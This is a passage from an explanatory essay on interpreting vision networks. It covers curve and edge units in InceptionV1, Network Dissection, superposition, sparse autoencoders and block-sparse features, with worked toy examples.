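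The fourth and third layers contain smaller curve units, and the layers before them contain line and edge units. A toy example shows how a curve unit can work. Suppose that each line unit outputs 3 for a line at its preferred orientation, 1 for a line 30° off and 0 for a line 60° off. The curve unit takes input from line units at three neighbouring positions. On the left, it has a weight of +1 for lines that rise to the right and −1 for lines that fall. In the middle, it has a weight of +1 for level lines. On the right, it has a weight of −1 for rising lines and +1 for falling lines.

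| Shape | Left | Middle | Right | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 3 − 0 | 3 | 3 − 0 | 9 |
| Pointed roof | 3 − 0 | 1 | 3 − 0 | 7 |
| Straight level line | 1 − 1 | 3 | 1 − 1 | 3 |
| Bowl | 0 − 3 | 3 | 0 − 3 | 0 |

Like the real units, the toy unit responds most to a smooth arch, somewhat less to an angle and weakly to a straight line, and is suppressed by a curve of the opposite orientation.

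Weights like these are also evidence about the line units. If the preferred orientation turns step by step along the arc, the curve unit is using each line unit's activation as a sign of a line at that angle. A later unit that only measured roughness could give every line unit the same weight at every position. Ablation could not establish that the line units are used as signs of lines at particular angles.

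In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) checked their interpretation of the weights by building the circuit themselves. They used a small Python program to set the weights of hundreds of units over five layers according to the algorithm they had inferred, without any training. On drawn curves, the artificial curve units had approximately the same activations as those of InceptionV1 over a range of radii and orientations.

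The reconstruction would probably have failed if the account of the weights were badly wrong. Still, the comparison shows only that the described algorithm is sufficient to produce this tuning, and it used drawn curves, which lack the clutter of photographs. Explaining how the curve units work also doesn't establish how much InceptionV1's answers depend on them.

Tests with drawn curves can also mislead in the next layer. One unit there looks like a curve detector in these tests, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and colleagues can tell abstract shapes from objects in the world for most of the network, but in this layer they had to use their judgement.

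### Does the choice of axes matter?

All these studies treat the unit as the natural thing to study. Szegedy and colleagues questioned this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They compared the images that most excited single units in a high layer with those that most excited random weighted combinations of units, and the two sets looked equally coherent. If a random combination is as meaningful as a single unit, there seems to be little point in cataloguing the units.

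Bau and colleagues reached the opposite result in *Network Dissection* (2017), using a score in place of a person's impression. Their photographs have labels for individual pixels, covering roughly 1,200 concepts. For each unit, they highlight the parts of the photographs where its activation is unusually high and compare these with the pixels that belong to a concept:

overlap = (pixels both highlighted and labelled) / (pixels highlighted, labelled or both)

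If a unit highlights 100 pixels, 150 pixels are labelled "grass", and 50 pixels are in both groups, the union contains 200 pixels and the overlap is 0.25. A unit gets a label if its best overlap exceeds 0.04. This standard is lenient, since ten shared pixels would be enough in this example.

Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units are special by rotating a layer's activations. With two units, a rotation by 45° replaces the activations a₁ and a₂ with (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2. The rotation can be reversed, so no information is lost, but each new number mixes both activations. The number of labelled units fell after such a rotation, so the original axes fitted human concepts better than random axes did.

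The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. A random mixture contains many units, and the few images that activate it most could well be ones in which a single unit is extremely active. These images would then look as coherent as that unit's own top images, even though the mixture's weaker activations mean little. The overlap score can reveal this difference because it covers all the places where the activation is high.

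ReLU acts on each unit separately, which is one clear reason to think units are special. Klindt and colleagues mention this as the usual explanation for why units are interpretable. How well units line up with concepts also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout, switching off a random half of the units in its fifth convolutional layer at each training step. Far fewer units in that layer could then be labelled with a concept, although accuracy was only two percentage points lower than without dropout.

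We can learn little from this about edge detectors. Bau and colleagues rotated AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, and their labels cover objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, but not edges or lines. A unit that detected edges perfectly would therefore fail the test unless its activations happened to coincide with some texture or colour.

In the first layer, mixing units can even leave them as easy to interpret as before. Adding the horizontal-edge kernel to its vertical counterpart gives

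| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −2 |

which is a perfectly good kernel for diagonal edges. Mixing 64 kernels with different stripe widths and colours would usually give something closer to noise. So whether a rotation destroys the meaning depends on which units it mixes.

### Directions clearer than units

Comparing the units with random directions is a weak test, because well-chosen directions might still be clearer than the units. Klindt and colleagues looked for such directions in an early, 256-unit layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They averaged each unit's activation over each image, grouped images with similar averages into clusters, and derived a direction from each cluster.

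Each direction's score was the average similarity of the five images that excited it most, as measured by another trained network. This measure agreed moderately well with human judgements about units in early layers. Directions were clearer than units by this score. A direction's top images also made it easier than a unit's did to predict which of two further images would excite it, including when those two were not extreme cases. The directions' advantage was largest when similarity was measured by colour.

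The comparison favours the clusters. Images that look alike tend to produce similar activations, so grouping images by activation tends to produce groups that look alike. Averaging over the image also reduces an edge unit to a measure of how much edge the image contains, without recording where the edges are. The result does show that units are not the clearest possible parts of an early layer, but it is weaker evidence that the network itself uses the clearer parts.

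### Storing three features in two units

Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 a reason why the best directions might not coincide with units. A network may need more features than it has units, and it can store them as overlapping directions as long as few of them occur together. They named this superposition. Two units are enough for an example:

| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Edge: max(0, u₁ − u₂) | Mesh: max(0, u₂ − u₁) | Red: max(0, u₁ + u₂ − 3) |
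|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal edge | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wire mesh | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Red patch | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge and mesh together | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Here u₁ and u₂ are the activations of the two units, and the last three columns are units in the next layer. The next layer can distinguish the three features when only one is present. When an edge and a mesh occur in the same patch, it detects neither and responds as it would to red, so the arrangement is useful only if that combination is rare.

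The difference between the two units' activations is a perfectly clean edge signal. Someone who examined unit 1 alone would miss this, because they would find that it responds to both horizontal edges and red patches and call it polysemantic. Ablating it would impair recognition of both. If superposition is common in early layers, a list of edge units will miss edge detectors that exist only as directions in activation space.

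### Filling the gaps between curve detectors

The preferred orientations of the ten curve units in InceptionV1 leave two sizeable ranges uncovered. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves of two quite different orientations, cover part of these ranges and seem to be a case of superposition.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, searched for the missing detectors with sparse autoencoders, the kind of second network that Bozoukov also trained. Such a network describes each set of activations x at one position as a sum of a few directions:

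x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The dᵢ are the learned directions, b is a constant, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of direction i, which Gorton calls a feature's activation. Training balances error against a penalty on the fᵢ, as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding. But the autoencoder works on a layer's activations instead of image patches, and it calculates the amounts in a single step.

Gorton trained one autoencoder on each of the first five layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as the layer or branch had units. In the fifth layer, some features closely matched known curve units, while others responded to drawn curves at orientations that no curve unit covered. One double curve unit split mainly into two single curve features and one remaining double feature.

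Earlier layers gave similar results. A second-layer unit that could not be classified in the InceptionV1 survey split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of activation, not just the highest, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of such descriptions. She presents her findings as examples and does not claim to have measured how typical they are.

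When Gorton increased the penalty, the double curve unit's remaining double feature became weaker and the two single features became stronger. This fits her earlier suspicion that the double feature was a failure of the method. But the researcher chooses the penalty, and an experiment whose answer changes with that choice does not settle how many curve features the network has.

A second difficulty is that a feature may be spread across several branches or layers. Gorton trained each of her autoencoders for the fourth and fifth layers on a single branch, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch whose kernel size suited it. When she later trained on all branches of the fifth layer together, no feature lay entirely in the branch with 5×5 kernels. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated there, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive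 weights in that branch. Bozoukov reports examples of features spread across layers.

Vision transformers also have curve features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes some and plots their responses to drawn curves at different angles, as in the InceptionV1 study. For each angle, the plots give the highest activation over all curvatures and positions. This identifies the preferred angle well but hides how weakly the feature may respond to most curves at that angle. The same networks contain features that depend on a patch's position in the image, so not every interpretable feature represents a visual pattern.

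### One circle or many detectors

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, June 2026) raised the more basic objection that the additional curve detectors are real responses, but their number reflects the method more than the network. The orientation of a curve is a continuous quantity that returns to its start after 360°, and two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, are enough to record it. A sparse autoencoder has to describe this circle with separate directions, and the sparsity penalty encourages it to use few of them at a time. It therefore cuts the circle into slices and assigns a feature to each.

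Fel and colleagues propose grouping directions into blocks and penalising the number of active blocks, while letting activations vary freely within each active block. In InceptionV1, a single block of 16 directions responded to curves of every orientation, whereas each unit or autoencoder feature covered only a narrow range. As the orientation turned through 360°, 59% of the variation in the block's output followed a pattern with one cycle, 18% a pattern with two and 12% a pattern with three. A unit that draws on the two-cycle pattern responds equally to curves 180° apart, which may explain why some earlier curve units respond roughly equally to such curves.

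They tested the method on artificial data with known features, some of them curved, such as circles and spheres. Blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each feature, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But they had made these data by adding up a few such features at a time, which is what the method assumes. They also tested it on DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels, which was not built to fit the method. Blocks of two to four directions described its activations more briefly than single directions did, and the blocks used about three dimensions on average even when they could use up to 16.

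The curve block's 16 directions could cover all orientations without the network treating orientation as one quantity. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that enough repeating patterns can describe any response, so they compare their result with a random baseline. The next layer of InceptionV1 still receives the activations of individual units, each cut off at zero by its own ReLU. To show that the network uses the circle as a whole, one would have to find later weights that depend on it.

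The objection also applies to edge units. The direction of an edge from bright to dark can be any angle around a circle, and the horizontal-edge and vertical-edge kernels are together enough to determine it, since their weighted sums vary as the cosine and sine of that angle. A first layer with eight edge orientations samples one continuous quantity at eight points rather than containing eight separate facts about edges, and a different training run could sample it at other points.
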